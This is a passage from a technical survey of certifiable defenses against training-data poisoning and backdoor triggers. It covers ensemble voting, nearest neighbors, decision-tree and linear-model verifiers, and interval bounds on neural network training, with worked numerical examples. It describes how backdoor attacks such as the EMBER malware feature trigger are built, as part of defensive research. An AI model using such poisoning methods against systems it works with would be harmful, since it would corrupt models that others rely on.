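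The simplest f-divergence is total variation, the most that an attack can change the probability of any outcome. As with bagging, the prediction holds if the winner's lead is more than twice this amount. To bound it, Rose and Oprea group the samples by the number of poisoned examples they contain, s, and take a weighted average. For Gaussian noise,

TV ≤ Σ P(s) · [2Φ(√(sε² + ε_test²) / 2σ) − 1],

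where the sum runs over s, P(s) is the binomial probability of s, ε is the limit on the change to each training example, and ε_test is the limit on the trigger.

For example, suppose the samples contain 100 images, 1% of the training set is poisoned, ε = ε_test = 1, and σ = 2.

| Poisoned images in the sample | Share of samples | Total variation within this group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0.20 |
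| 1 | 37.0% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.38 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | about 0.43 |

The weighted average is 0.27, so the winner must lead by 0.54, for example by 77% to 23%. Even samples with no poison have a total variation of 0.20, because the trigger is always present. Plain bagging would treat the 63% of samples that contain a poisoned image as fully compromised, and could certify nothing even without a trigger. Noise without sampling could certify nothing either, because with all 130 poisoned images in every training set, the total variation is 0.996. The winner would need a lead of 1.992, and the largest possible lead is 1.

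Total variation alone gives too loose a bound for stronger attacks. With 2% poison and σ = 1, the bound is about 0.59, so the required lead would be 1.18, but a lead can't exceed 1. Rose and Oprea use the whole family of hockey-stick divergences, which retain more information about rare outcomes and give better bounds for lopsided votes. Against the same attack, they can certify a prediction with about 96% of the vote.

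Rose and Oprea tested this defense on the ones and sevens with samples of 100 images and σ of 0.75 or 1. The attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1 but could not change labels. With 2% of the training images poisoned (about 260), the defense certified over 45% of test images as correct, while RAB certified none.

CIFAR-10 is much harder. At the smallest poison rate in the comparison, RAB certified 95.9% of the ones and sevens but only 18.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, and it certified no CIFAR-10 images at the higher rates. Sampling removes most of the poison but cannot remove the trigger. Rose and Oprea limited each change to a length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and used noise with σ of 0.5 or 0.75. At σ = 0.5, the winning class needs 84% of the vote to withstand the trigger alone if the rest goes to a single rival. A network learning ten classes from 1,000 noisy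 photographs will rarely be that consistent.

Limiting how much the attacker can change each example's features helps only when the limit is small. In Rose and Oprea's triggerless tests on MNIST, the certified poison rate was much larger than with plain bagging when each image could change by at most 1, but nearly the same when the limit was 2. Random label changes improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes, because the label is a single value and nothing else in the example makes up for losing it.

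The analysis also suggests that BagFlip is more robust than its certificate guarantees. Rose and Oprea's bound is the same as BagFlip's, and both cover learners that use information about which examples were sampled. BagFlip's models do not use this information, so an attack on them may be less effective than the bound allows.

### Counting only verified votes

*PECAN* combines DPA with programs that verify a network's answer over a range of inputs, which avoids the need for random noise. Training works as in DPA. At test time, the defender checks whether each model would give the same answer for every change the attacker could make to the input. A model that fails the check counts as an abstention in the certificate, because a trigger might change its vote to any class.

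Let N₁ be the number of verified votes for the winner, N₂ the number of verified votes for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of abstentions. If r training examples are poisoned, the winner keeps at least N₁ − r votes and the runner-up gets at most N₂ + N₃ + r. The certified radius is therefore

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is one if the runner-up would win a tie and zero otherwise. If the number being halved is negative, there is no certificate, even against a trigger without poison.

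The earlier vote of 33 for truck, 9 for car and 8 for other classes had a radius of 12. Suppose the check succeeds for 27 of the truck votes, 6 of the car votes and 5 of the others. The remaining 12 votes are abstentions, so the radius falls to ⌊(27 − 6 − 12)/2⌋ = 4. Each truck vote that fails the check reduces the margin by two, because it may switch from truck to car.

The formula as Zhang and colleagues state it picks the runner-up from the plain vote, before any checks, which is unsafe with three or more classes. Suppose truck has 15 verified votes, car has 10 unverified votes and ship has 9 verified votes. Car is the runner-up, so the formula gives a radius of ⌊(15 − 0 − 10)/2⌋ = 2. But a trigger that moved the ten unverified votes to ship would make ship win by 19 to 15 without any poison. Setting N₂ to the largest number of verified votes for any rival corrects the error. The original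 formula is safe with only two classes, as in malware detection.

For most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds on a network's scores that hold for every allowed input and trains the network to keep these bounds tight. The check never passes an answer that an allowed change could alter, but it may fail one that no allowed change could alter.

When the attacker could change one feature of the test input, PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip on CIFAR-10 and EMBER. On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 partitions did better at every poison rate. With 1,200 partitions it did better only up to 0.42% poison, and with 600 only up to 0.23%. Like DPA, PECAN doesn't use sampling, so the defender can use the same models for any number of predictions.

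### A test on malware

EMBER describes each program by 2,351 features, such as the number of sections in the file, and has 600,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues attacked it with a method that looks for the features that matter most to a malware detector. The attacker sets these features to chosen values in some of the harmless training programs, so the detector learns to treat those values as signs that a program is harmless. The attacker then gives malware the same values. In this test, the attacker altered three features and 0.1% of the training set.

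| Defense | Triggered malware: wrong | Triggered malware: correct | Triggered malware: no answer | Clean test set: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest (a filter for outliers) | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% |
| DPA | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| CROWN-IBP on a single model | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
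| PECAN, answering without a certificate | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% |
| Feature partitioning | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |

PECAN let through very little of the triggered malware, but it gave no answer for more than half of the clean test set. The attack modified 600 programs, which count as 1,200 changes. To certify a prediction against that many changes with 3,000 partitions, PECAN needs at least 2,700 verified votes for one answer. Each model is trained on only about 200 programs, so such agreement is rare, and requiring each vote to be verified makes it rarer.

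If PECAN's theorem holds, the trigger cannot have changed any certified answer. The remaining 2.2% should therefore be programs that the ensemble would have misclassified even without an attack.

When Zhang and colleagues made PECAN classify every program, even without a certificate, the attack succeeded 25.5% of the time. That was slightly less often than against the best filter, but PECAN was also less accurate than that filter on clean programs. PECAN therefore offers little benefit on this dataset to a defender who needs an answer for every program. It helps much more if the defender can send uncertain cases to a person.

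### Splitting the features instead

Hammoudeh and Lowd's defense, feature partition aggregation, divides the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. Each model is trained on all 600,000 programs but uses only its own share of the 2,351 features. An attacker who changes three features can affect at most three models, regardless of how many training programs were altered. The vote margin then gives a radius measured in features.

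This suits the malware attack, which always uses the same three features. In the table, feature partitioning let through less triggered malware than any other defense and classified far more of the clean test set correctly than PECAN did. But the guarantee fails if the attacker changes labels or adds or removes training examples, because every model learns from every example. A trigger whose position varies is also a problem, because it can change different features in different examples and so affect many models.

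Photographs lose much more than tables of features when a defender divides them up. Zhang and colleagues tested feature partitioning against 8-by-8-pixel patches on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and birds. Each patch covers 64 of a photograph's 1,024 pixels and can affect up to 64 models, so the defense needs well over a hundred models for the unaffected ones to outvote the rest. With 256 models, each received only four pixels and predicted no better than chance, and the defense gave no answer for any photograph.

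### How large a trigger can a certificate cover?

Most of the guarantees above cover triggers much smaller than those in published attacks. Rose and Oprea certify changes with a length of 1 on handwritten digits, but a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background has a length of 4. With σ = 1, the winning class would need more than 99.99% of the vote to withstand that patch, even if the attacker had not touched the training data. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models cannot establish such a high share when the accepted error has to cover the whole test set. An 8 by 8 patch on a color photograph can have a length of almost 14. BagFlip limits the number of changed pixels instead of the length of the change, but according to Zhang and colleagues its certified accuracy against such patches is also zero. Inserting a phrase into a text can change the text's length and shift every later word,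 and none of these limits describes such a change well.

A check designed for one shape of trigger can tolerate larger changes. Zhang and colleagues replaced CROWN-IBP in PECAN with PatchGuard++, a test-time defense against patches, and poisoned 0.2% of the training images. On the airplane and bird images, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time without a defense, 6.2% against DPA and 0.9% against PECAN. PECAN gave no answer for about 77% of the images with a patch, compared with 69% for DPA.

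On MNIST, DPA and PECAN were both wrong on 0.5% of the images with a patch and correct on 80.9%. The results were identical because Zhang and colleagues had tuned PECAN's patch check for the best balance between correct answers and successful attacks, and on MNIST the best setting made PECAN the same as DPA. The check added nothing because the patches rarely fooled the models unless the training data was also poisoned. A defender who cannot put a limit on the trigger can still use a triggerless certificate, but has to test separately how often likely triggers fool models trained on clean data.

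## Can robustness be verified directly for trees, nearest neighbors and linear models?

The defenses described so far replace ordinary training with a procedure that is easier to reason about, such as a vote among many models. This is a poor choice for someone who chose a small decision tree because people can read it. Direct verification does not change the learning algorithm. Given a training set, a test input and the allowed changes to the data, a verifier tries to decide whether any of those changes would alter the prediction.

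Retraining on every possible clean dataset would show whether a model is robust. But if an attacker may have inserted 10 of 1,000 examples, there are roughly 10^23 such datasets, and a computer that trained a million models a second would need billions of years to train on them all. If the attacker may instead have deleted examples, the missing ones could have had any values, so the number of possible datasets is often infinite.

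A verifier must therefore cover many datasets with one calculation, which may make it less precise. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, call a verifier sound if it never certifies a false claim and complete if it certifies every true one. Suppose that seven of ten predictions are robust. A sound but incomplete verifier might certify only five of them. The five uncertified predictions would then include two robust ones and three that an attacker can change, and the verifier's output does not distinguish between them. A sound and complete verifier certifies exactly those seven, so if it does not certify a prediction, an attack on that prediction exists.

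### Nearest neighbors

The k-nearest-neighbors method finds the k training examples closest to the test input and returns their most common label. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that this vote already provides a certificate.

Suppose that k is 1,001 and that 700 neighbors vote for truck, 200 for car and 101 for other classes. An inserted example becomes a neighbor only by displacing the farthest one. If the attacker deletes a neighbor, the next closest example takes its place. A modification also changes at most one vote, although it counts as two changes in DPA. In the worst case, each change turns a truck vote into a car vote. After 249 changes, truck still leads by 451 to 449, and one more makes it 450 to 450. The radius is therefore 249 if car wins ties and 250 if truck does. In general, it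 is

r = ⌈(n_a − n_b + t) / 2⌉ − 1,

where n_a and n_b are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is one if the winner would win a tie and zero otherwise, and the outer brackets mean rounding up.

This radius is exact for an attacker who can change labels, since relabeling 250 of the truck neighbors as cars produces the tie. It can be far too low for an attacker who can only insert examples. The best such attack inserts copies of the test photograph with the label "car", but these copies displace the farthest neighbors, whatever their labels. The attacker needs only 250 copies if the 250 farthest neighbors are all trucks, but 501 if the 301 neighbors that are not trucks are the farthest. A defender can find the exact number by sorting the neighbors by distance and trying one more insertion at a time for each rival class.

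The proof requires a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally distant examples, and the attacker's examples must not affect how the rule ranks the clean ones. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking examples by a hash of their content. The attacker must also be unable to influence the distances. In most of their experiments, they described each image with a fixed formula based on the directions of its edges, because an attacker might have poisoned a pretrained network. When they used CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 500 poisoned examples improved by 43.0%, but that guarantee assumes that nobody poisoned those pairs.

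Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000, so even unanimous neighbors give a certified radius of only about 2,500. A larger k makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the poisoning budget grows, but lowers accuracy without poisoning. With parameters chosen to give similar accuracy without poisoning, nearest neighbors had higher certified accuracy than bagging and DPA. They also report certificates for backdoor attacks, but these cover only test images with one particular trigger, a white square in the corner, and not triggers designed by the attacker.

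A variant of the method lets every training example within a fixed distance of the input vote, however many there are. This allows a joint guarantee for test inputs with different predicted labels. Suppose one photograph is classified as a cat and another as a truck, each by a lead of 500 votes, and the attacker can modify 300 examples. Neither prediction has an individual certificate at that budget. The modified examples could add 300 votes for the same rival on both photographs, which would cut both leads to 200. To overturn both predictions, the attacker would also have to remove about 200 cat votes and 200 truck votes. Each example has only one original label, so this would take about 400 modifications, and at least one prediction survives. On MNIST, at 1,000 poisoned examples, this reasoning raised certified accuracy by 15.1%. The reasoning fails when the number of neighbors is fixed,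 because one inserted example can displace a cat near the first photograph and a truck near the second.

All these calculations assume k is fixed. But people often choose k by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data, which the attacker may have poisoned. Suppose there are 40 errors in this test with k = 1,001 and 41 with k = 11. A couple of poisoned examples could reverse this order, so that k = 11 is chosen. If 8 of the 11 closest neighbors are cars, the prediction then changes from truck to car despite the radius of 249.

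*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) presents a method that can prove or disprove robustness and covers both the learning phase and the prediction. It first tries to certify the input with a quick calculation that is sound but incomplete. If this fails, it narrows down the datasets that could change the prediction and searches them for one that does, reusing earlier computations to save time. Finding such a dataset proves that the prediction is not robust.

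### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input using a series of yes-or-no questions. The learning algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes, divides the data by the answer and repeats the process on each part. A single training example can change the first question, and therefore the rest of the tree.

Consider ten e-mails with 1 to 10 links. Those with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 links are ordinary, and the others are spam. The tree has one question, of the form "At most c links?", and the algorithm chooses c to minimize

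n₁ · 2p₁(1 − p₁) + n₂ · 2p₂(1 − p₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of e-mails on the two sides and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of spam among them. A cost of zero means perfect separation. Here, "At most 4" and "At most 6" tie for the lowest cost.

Now suppose that an attacker may have inserted one of the ten e-mails. Removing the spam with five links makes "At most 6" perfect, and removing the ordinary e-mail with six links makes "At most 4" perfect. The first tree classifies a new e-mail with five links as ordinary and the second classifies it as spam, so its prediction is not robust. In all eleven possible datasets, the best question is one of these two, so a new e-mail with three links is always classified as ordinary.

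Drews and colleagues built a verifier called Antidote that reaches such conclusions without going through the datasets. It uses the counts on each side of a question to calculate a range that contains the question's cost whichever e-mail is removed. Their formulas give the following ranges for this example.

| Question | Yes: ordinary, spam | No: ordinary, spam | Cost with all ten | Calculated range |
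|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 2, 0 | 3, 5 | 3.75 | 2.29 to 4.90 |
| At most 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 2.86 | 1.33 to 3.89 |
| At most 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 5 | 1.67 | 0 to 2.40 |
| At most 5 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3.20 | 0 to 5.00 |
| At most 6 | 5, 1 | 0, 4 | 1.67 | 0 to 2.40 |

The ranges for 7 and 8 are the same as those for 3 and 2, respectively. The range for "At most 4" ends at 2.40, so the learner can choose only questions whose ranges begin at or below 2.40. This rules out "At most 1" and "At most 9", whose ranges begin at 3.00, and leaves seven candidates. An e-mail with two links is on the "yes" side of all seven, and ordinary e-mails outnumber spam on that side even after the worst removal. Antidote can therefore certify the e-mail's classification.

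The e-mail with three links is also robust, but Antidote can't certify it. "At most 2" is still a candidate, and it would put the e-mail on the side where spam leads by 5 to 3. The ranges are too wide because the calculation combines extremes that cannot occur together. For "At most 4", it pairs the size of a group of six e-mails with proportions that are possible only in a group of five. The true score of that question never exceeds 1.67, and exact ranges would have ruled out "At most 2".

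For a deeper tree, Antidote repeats the calculation, but only along the path that the test input takes. It can keep a separate record for each candidate question, which is more precise, or merge the records, which saves time and memory. Drews and colleagues tested both versions on datasets of flowers and tumors with 120 to 664 training examples, and on the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens. For one image of a seven, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that up to 192 inserted examples could not have changed the prediction. Checking this by retraining would have meant training about 10^432 models.

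The table shows the results with separate records when each pixel is either black or white and the attacker may have inserted up to 64 images, about 0.5% of the training set.

| Questions in a row | Accuracy without poisoning | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 97.4% | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 97.8% | 32 seconds |
| 4 | 98.3% | 933 seconds |

With three questions and separate records, Antidote certified 52 of 100 test images. Merging the records cut the time to 0.7 seconds, but Antidote then certified only 15 images. With four questions and 128 possible insertions, it always exceeded the one-hour limit when it kept the records separate, and it certified only one image when it merged them.

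Gray pixels make certification harder because the learner can place a threshold between any two brightness values in the data, and each removal can create new thresholds. With two questions, Antidote certified 38 of 100 images against 64 insertions, taking about 800 seconds per image. With three, it ran out of time on every image, even at a budget of 0.05%.

A deeper tree isn't necessarily easier to attack. On the flower data, a tree with one question has a leaf split evenly between two species, so one example can decide the prediction. A second question separates the two species and makes the predictions more stable. When the proof fails for a deeper tree, the tree may or may not be robust.

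### Other ways for the data to be wrong

Antidote assumes the attacker only inserts examples. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends it to missing examples, wrong labels and combinations of these, and lets the user restrict the errors to one group of people. Suppose four of the five job applicants on one side of a question in the tree were accepted. If one label may be wrong, the true acceptance rate is between 3/5 and 5/5. If one applicant may be missing, it is between 4/6 and 5/6, a range that covers infinitely many possible applicants. If the only possible error is that a Black applicant was wrongly rejected, the rate is between 4/5 and 5/5, and the prediction is safe.

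They tested trees with one or two questions. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they certified 71.5% of predictions when 0.1% of the 4,629 training labels could be wrong, but only 3.0% when 1% could be. On a census dataset of 32,561 people, they certified 72.9% of predictions at 0.1% and 34.8% at 0.4%, and at higher rates the verifier ran out of memory at 96 gigabytes. When only women with low recorded incomes could have wrong labels, it certified 25.8% of predictions at 1%. These figures include wrong predictions, so they are not certified accuracies.

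The average can hide large differences between groups. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, Meyer and colleagues certified the predictions for 50.4% of White women and for no Black people. When they altered the data at random and retrained, they also found more reversed predictions among Black people, which suggests that the gap is real and not just a result of the approximations in their incomplete verifier. For many other inputs, they could neither certify the prediction nor find a change that reversed it.

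### Linear models

Least squares allows an exact answer if only the labels can change. Let X be the table of training inputs, y the list of labels and x the test input. The prediction is

xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ,

the same kind of weighted sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues used for random label flips. Since the labels don't affect the weights, changing one label has the same effect whatever happens to the others, and the worst attack simply changes the labels with the largest effects.

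Suppose a company fits a straight line relating salary to experience, using four employees with 0, 2, 4 and 6 years of experience who earn 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars. For a new employee with eight years, the predicted salary is a weighted sum of these four salaries, with weights −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 80 thousand. The second employee's salary has no effect on this prediction because its weight is 0. If one recorded salary may be wrong by up to 10 thousand, the worst case is an error in the last one, which has the largest weight, and the prediction lies between 70 and 90 thousand. If two may be wrong by that much, it lies between 65 and 95 thousand.

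Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) use this method in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* to study datasets that might have come out differently because of attackers, errors or discrimination. For classification, they label the two classes −1 and 1 and check whether the prediction can cross zero. The table shows the share of predictions that no allowed set of label changes can reverse.

| Task | 0.1% of labels wrong | 1% | 2% | 5% |
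|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approval | 93.9% | 61.3% | 33.7% | 0.4% |
| Income above $50,000 | 91.1% | 50.7% | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 98.3% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 13.1% |

Because the method is exact, any prediction it doesn't certify can be reversed. For almost half of the people in the income data, changing the right 1% of the labels can reverse the prediction. Stronger regularization, which keeps the model's coefficients small, makes predictions more robust but less accurate.

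The result also depends on which labels are in doubt. When 12% of the income labels can change, no prediction is robust. If the only possible error is that White people's incomes were wrongly recorded as high, more than 60% of predictions are robust. A user who suspects discrimination must decide whether to treat one group's incomes as too low or another's as too high, and the choice can change the conclusion about the same person.

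The exact method repeats the calculation for each test input. To save time, Meyer and colleagues also calculate a range for each coefficient once and apply the ranges to every input. In the salary example with one wrong record, the starting salary lies between 33 and 47 and the yearly raise between 3.5 and 6.5. Combining the extremes gives a prediction between 61 and 99, almost twice as wide as the true range. No single error produces both extremes, because overstating the first employee's salary raises the line's starting point but makes the line less steep. For 10,000 people in the income data, the shortcut took 31 seconds instead of 384. In one comparison with 2% of labels in doubt, 80% of predictions were robust, but the shortcut couldn't prove that any of them were.

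If the attacker can also change the training inputs, the weights change and the simple sum no longer works. Many linear models also learn in small steps from batches of data instead of by a formula. Sosnin and colleagues handle both cases by writing the whole training run as one optimization problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker alters each example. Any solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also calculates a limit that no attack can exceed. If the best attack found reaches that limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the limit is still a sound certificate. The result holds only for one set of starting weights and one order of the data.

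Their models are small. On one dataset of 320 patients, they found the most disruptive way to alter 50 labels by a limited amount. On another, with 100 artificial training examples and nine features, the solver proved its answer exact within an hour only for five or fewer label flips. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100. Sosnin and colleagues could solve cases of up to about four flips by trying every combination, so for label flips their method handles only slightly more than brute force does. It is more useful when the attacker can replace examples with arbitrary new ones, because there are then infinitely many possibilities to try. Rose and Oprea list other recent certificates for particular learners, including one that uses linear programming for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap.

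## Can the training of a neural network be verified directly?

For a linear model, a verifier can sometimes write the prediction as a weighted sum of the labels and use that sum to find the worst attack. No such formula exists for an ordinary neural network. Its training consists of many small updates, each starting from the weights produced by the earlier ones. A poisoned example in the first batch shifts the weights, which changes the gradients of all later examples, including the clean ones.

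In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) compare verifying training with verifying a trained network against changes to the test input. The latter has no known efficient general solution, even though it involves only one input and a single pass through the network. Verifying training requires following the whole dataset through many forward and backward passes.

### Carrying an interval through every update

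Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower bound θ_L and an upper bound θ_U for every weight. Both start at the weight's initial value. At each update, they calculate a range, from g_L to g_U, that contains the average gradient under every allowed attack and for all weights within the current bounds. The new bounds are

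θ_L − αg_U and θ_U − αg_L,

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. Every weight that poisoned training could reach therefore stays between its bounds.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its estimate of how many days a parcel takes to arrive. The model starts with θ = 0 and trains on batches of four parcels with a learning rate of 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for a parcel that took y days is θ − y. The attacker can falsify one delivery time per batch by up to two days.

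The parcels in the first batch took 2, 4, 4 and 6 days, so the average gradient is −4 and clean training moves θ to 2. One false time can shift the average time by up to half a day in either direction, so the average gradient is between −4.5 and −3.5 and θ ends up between 1.75 and 2.25.

The second batch took 3, 4, 4 and 5 days. After the attack, the average time is between 3.5 and 4.5 days, and θ could be anywhere from 1.75 to 2.25. The lowest possible gradient is 1.75 − 4.5 = −2.75, and the highest is 2.25 − 3.5 = −1.25. The new bounds on θ are 1.75 + 0.625 = 2.375 and 2.25 + 1.375 = 3.625.

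This interval is wider than necessary. Its lower end combines a starting value of 1.75 with a gradient that occurs only if θ is 2.25. The new θ is halfway between the old one and the average delivery time, so it must lie between 2.625 and 3.375. The table continues the calculation for further batches with an average of four days.

| Updates | θ without poisoning | Calculated interval | Width | True width |
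|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.38 to 3.63 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.31 to 4.69 | 2.38 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 0.58 to 7.17 | 6.59 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 4.00 | −24.3 to 32.3 | 56.7 | 1.00 |

The true range levels off at one day because each update halves the effect of earlier poison. The calculated width is 1.5^t − 1 after t updates, so it grows exponentially. Batches of 40 parcels would make every width ten times smaller, since one false time would matter less, but the widths would grow at the same rate. A smaller learning rate doesn't help here either. At a rate of 0.05, the model needs 68 updates to get as close to four days as it does in five updates at 0.5, and the interval is then 26.6 days wide instead of 6.6.

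If the attacker can replace an example with anything, its gradient can be arbitrarily large. In that case, Sosnin and colleagues clip the gradients, much as DP-SGD does. With a limit of 6, a replaced parcel contributes between −6 and 6 to the first batch's sum, and θ ends up between 0.5 and 2.5 after one update.

A network adds another source of error because the method assumes, for each weight separately, that the attacker poisoned the examples that affect that weight most. But a real attack has to use the same poisoned examples for every weight. The intervals also widen as they pass through the layers, so deeper and wider networks get weaker guarantees.

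### What the interval method has certified

The budget applies to each batch, so a budget of 100 covers any 100 altered examples in the dataset, even if they all fall into one batch. The proof assumes that the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The times are for one update.

| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Batch size | Ordinary training | With bounds |
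|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 2 | 6,000 | 0.10 s | 0.96 s |
| Driving video | 31,573 | 2 | 10,000 | 42 s | 53 s |

The extra computation is modest in three of the four cases, but the training runs are unusually short. On MNIST, each batch is the entire dataset, so three passes make only three updates, and the network's input is 32 summary features instead of the 784 pixels. The basic network for electricity use has one hidden layer of 50 units. The networks for the scans and the video are larger, but most of their layers were trained beforehand on data assumed to be clean, and the certified training changed only the final layers.

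For the retinal scans, the network first learned to recognize disease without any examples of drusen, the rarest condition in the dataset. Sosnin and colleagues then added drusen scans that an attacker might have mislabeled, 3,000 to a batch. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, certified accuracy fell to its level before this extra training. A guarantee against backdoors was harder to get. Changing each pixel of the test image by 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoned training data.

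On MNIST, the interval method certified more than Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomized smoothing did when few labels were flipped, but it never did better than DPA. DPA needed 3,000 models for its result, while the interval method needed one.

Sosnin and colleagues also ran simple attacks on the electricity model. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, far inside the calculated bounds. Stronger attacks might move the weights further, so the method may account for only part of that gap. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to deletion requests and privacy, and tightens the bounds with mixed-integer programming.

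### Small changes to every example

*FullCert* uses the same kind of intervals against a different attacker, who can change every training input slightly and can also change the test input. Larger batches don't dilute such an attack. In Lorenz and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy was about the same with batches of 50 and 1,000.

Lorenz and colleagues explain why the intervals can grow without limit. Once the interval for a weight contains the best value, the verifier can no longer determine the direction of the next update. In the parcel example, this happens at the third update. They conclude that smaller learning rates and fewer updates should give better bounds. These aims conflict, and in their experiment certified accuracy was higher at a learning rate of 1.0 (75%) than at 0.01 (71%), which they attribute to faster convergence.

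The experiments used small networks trained on Two-Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, and on 9,831 MNIST images of ones and sevens. Without pretraining on clean data, certified accuracy was 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on the digits, where guessing would give about 50%. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about a fortieth of the smallest difference between two shades in an ordinary image file, so the certificate would not cover changing even one pixel by a single shade.

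A later paper, *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), removes the main source of growth by writing each update as an optimization problem in which the old weight is the same variable wherever it appears. For the parcels, this would give the true range at every update. With more than one weight, some error remains, because between updates the method keeps only a separate range for each weight and does not record which combinations are possible. The table shows certified accuracy on Two-Moons.

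| Largest change to each coordinate | Interval method of Sosnin and colleagues | *FullCert* | *MIBP-Cert* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The solver has to find a minimum and a maximum for every weight at every update. For a network with 1,000 weights and 100 updates, this means solving 200,000 optimization problems. Their difficulty also rises steeply with the size of the attack. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches during the first two updates when the allowed change was 0.01, and 174,552 when it was 0.1.

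In return, the user can describe unusual kinds of error. Lorenz and colleagues used a survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had not answered the mental health questions. Whatever the missing answers were, 98.6% of the model's predictions would have been the same. If people had rated their mental health up to one step too high, 91.5% would still have been the same. The model was right only 56.3% of the time.

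### Replacing the network with an infinitely wide one

Another approach avoids following the updates by studying an idealized network with infinitely many units in each layer. For each pair of inputs, the neural tangent kernel gives a number K that measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on the other. In the infinitely wide network, these numbers stay constant during training, so the final prediction depends only on them and on the labels.

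With a suitable loss and a penalty on large weights, the trained network is equivalent to a support vector machine. Its score for a test input x is

α₁y₁K(x₁, x) + α₂y₂K(x₂, x) + … + αₙyₙK(xₙ, x),

where the labels yᵢ are 1 or −1 and the sign of the score decides the class. The αᵢ are the importance that training gives to each example. An example that the machine classifies correctly with room to spare gets 0. One that it misclassifies or places too close to the boundary gets the maximum, C, and one exactly at the required distance gets something in between.

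*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) introduced this approach to poisoning, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applied it to label flips. A yes-or-no variable for each label records whether the attacker flips it, and other variables record which of the three rules applies to each example. The remaining conditions can be written as linear inequalities, so the result is a mixed-integer linear program. The solver searches for the flips that push the score furthest toward the other class. If the score keeps its sign under those flips, the prediction is robust.

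The program is easy to solve by hand if C is very small, because every example then gets the maximum importance and the score is a weighted vote. Suppose a test input has K values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the examples of the first class, and 0.5 and 0.4 with those of the second. The first class leads by 3.0 to 0.9. Flipping the most influential label narrows the lead to 2.1 to 1.8, and a second flip reverses the result. With a larger C, each flip can also change the importance of the other examples, so a solver is necessary. If the attacker can also alter the inputs, the K values become uncertain.

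The guarantee is weaker for a real network because, as Sosnin and colleagues note, such certificates are deterministic only at infinite width. A very wide network will usually give scores close to the idealized ones, so a prediction that is safe by a large margin in the calculation is probably safe in practice. A narrow margin offers little assurance, and an attack that the solver finds may fail on the real network. The certificate does have the advantage of not depending on a particular set of starting weights.

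The exact label certificate could not scale past graphs the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer, two citation networks of a few thousand scientific papers each. Gosch and colleagues use voting instead. Each partition has few labels and links, so its model is trained partly on its own predictions for unlabeled nodes and partly on artificial links. The method works with any graph network and gives guarantees against both false links and false labels.

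### The whole training run as one problem

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues applied to linear models is also defined for neural networks, and it does not assume infinite width. It has three groups of constraints.

- **Data:** The yes-or-no variables that mark the altered examples cannot add up to more than the budget, and every other example keeps its original values.
- **Training:** Every weight at every update is a variable. The constraints reproduce the forward pass, the gradients and the new weights. Each hidden unit outputs either its input or zero, so it needs a yes-or-no variable for each example in each update.
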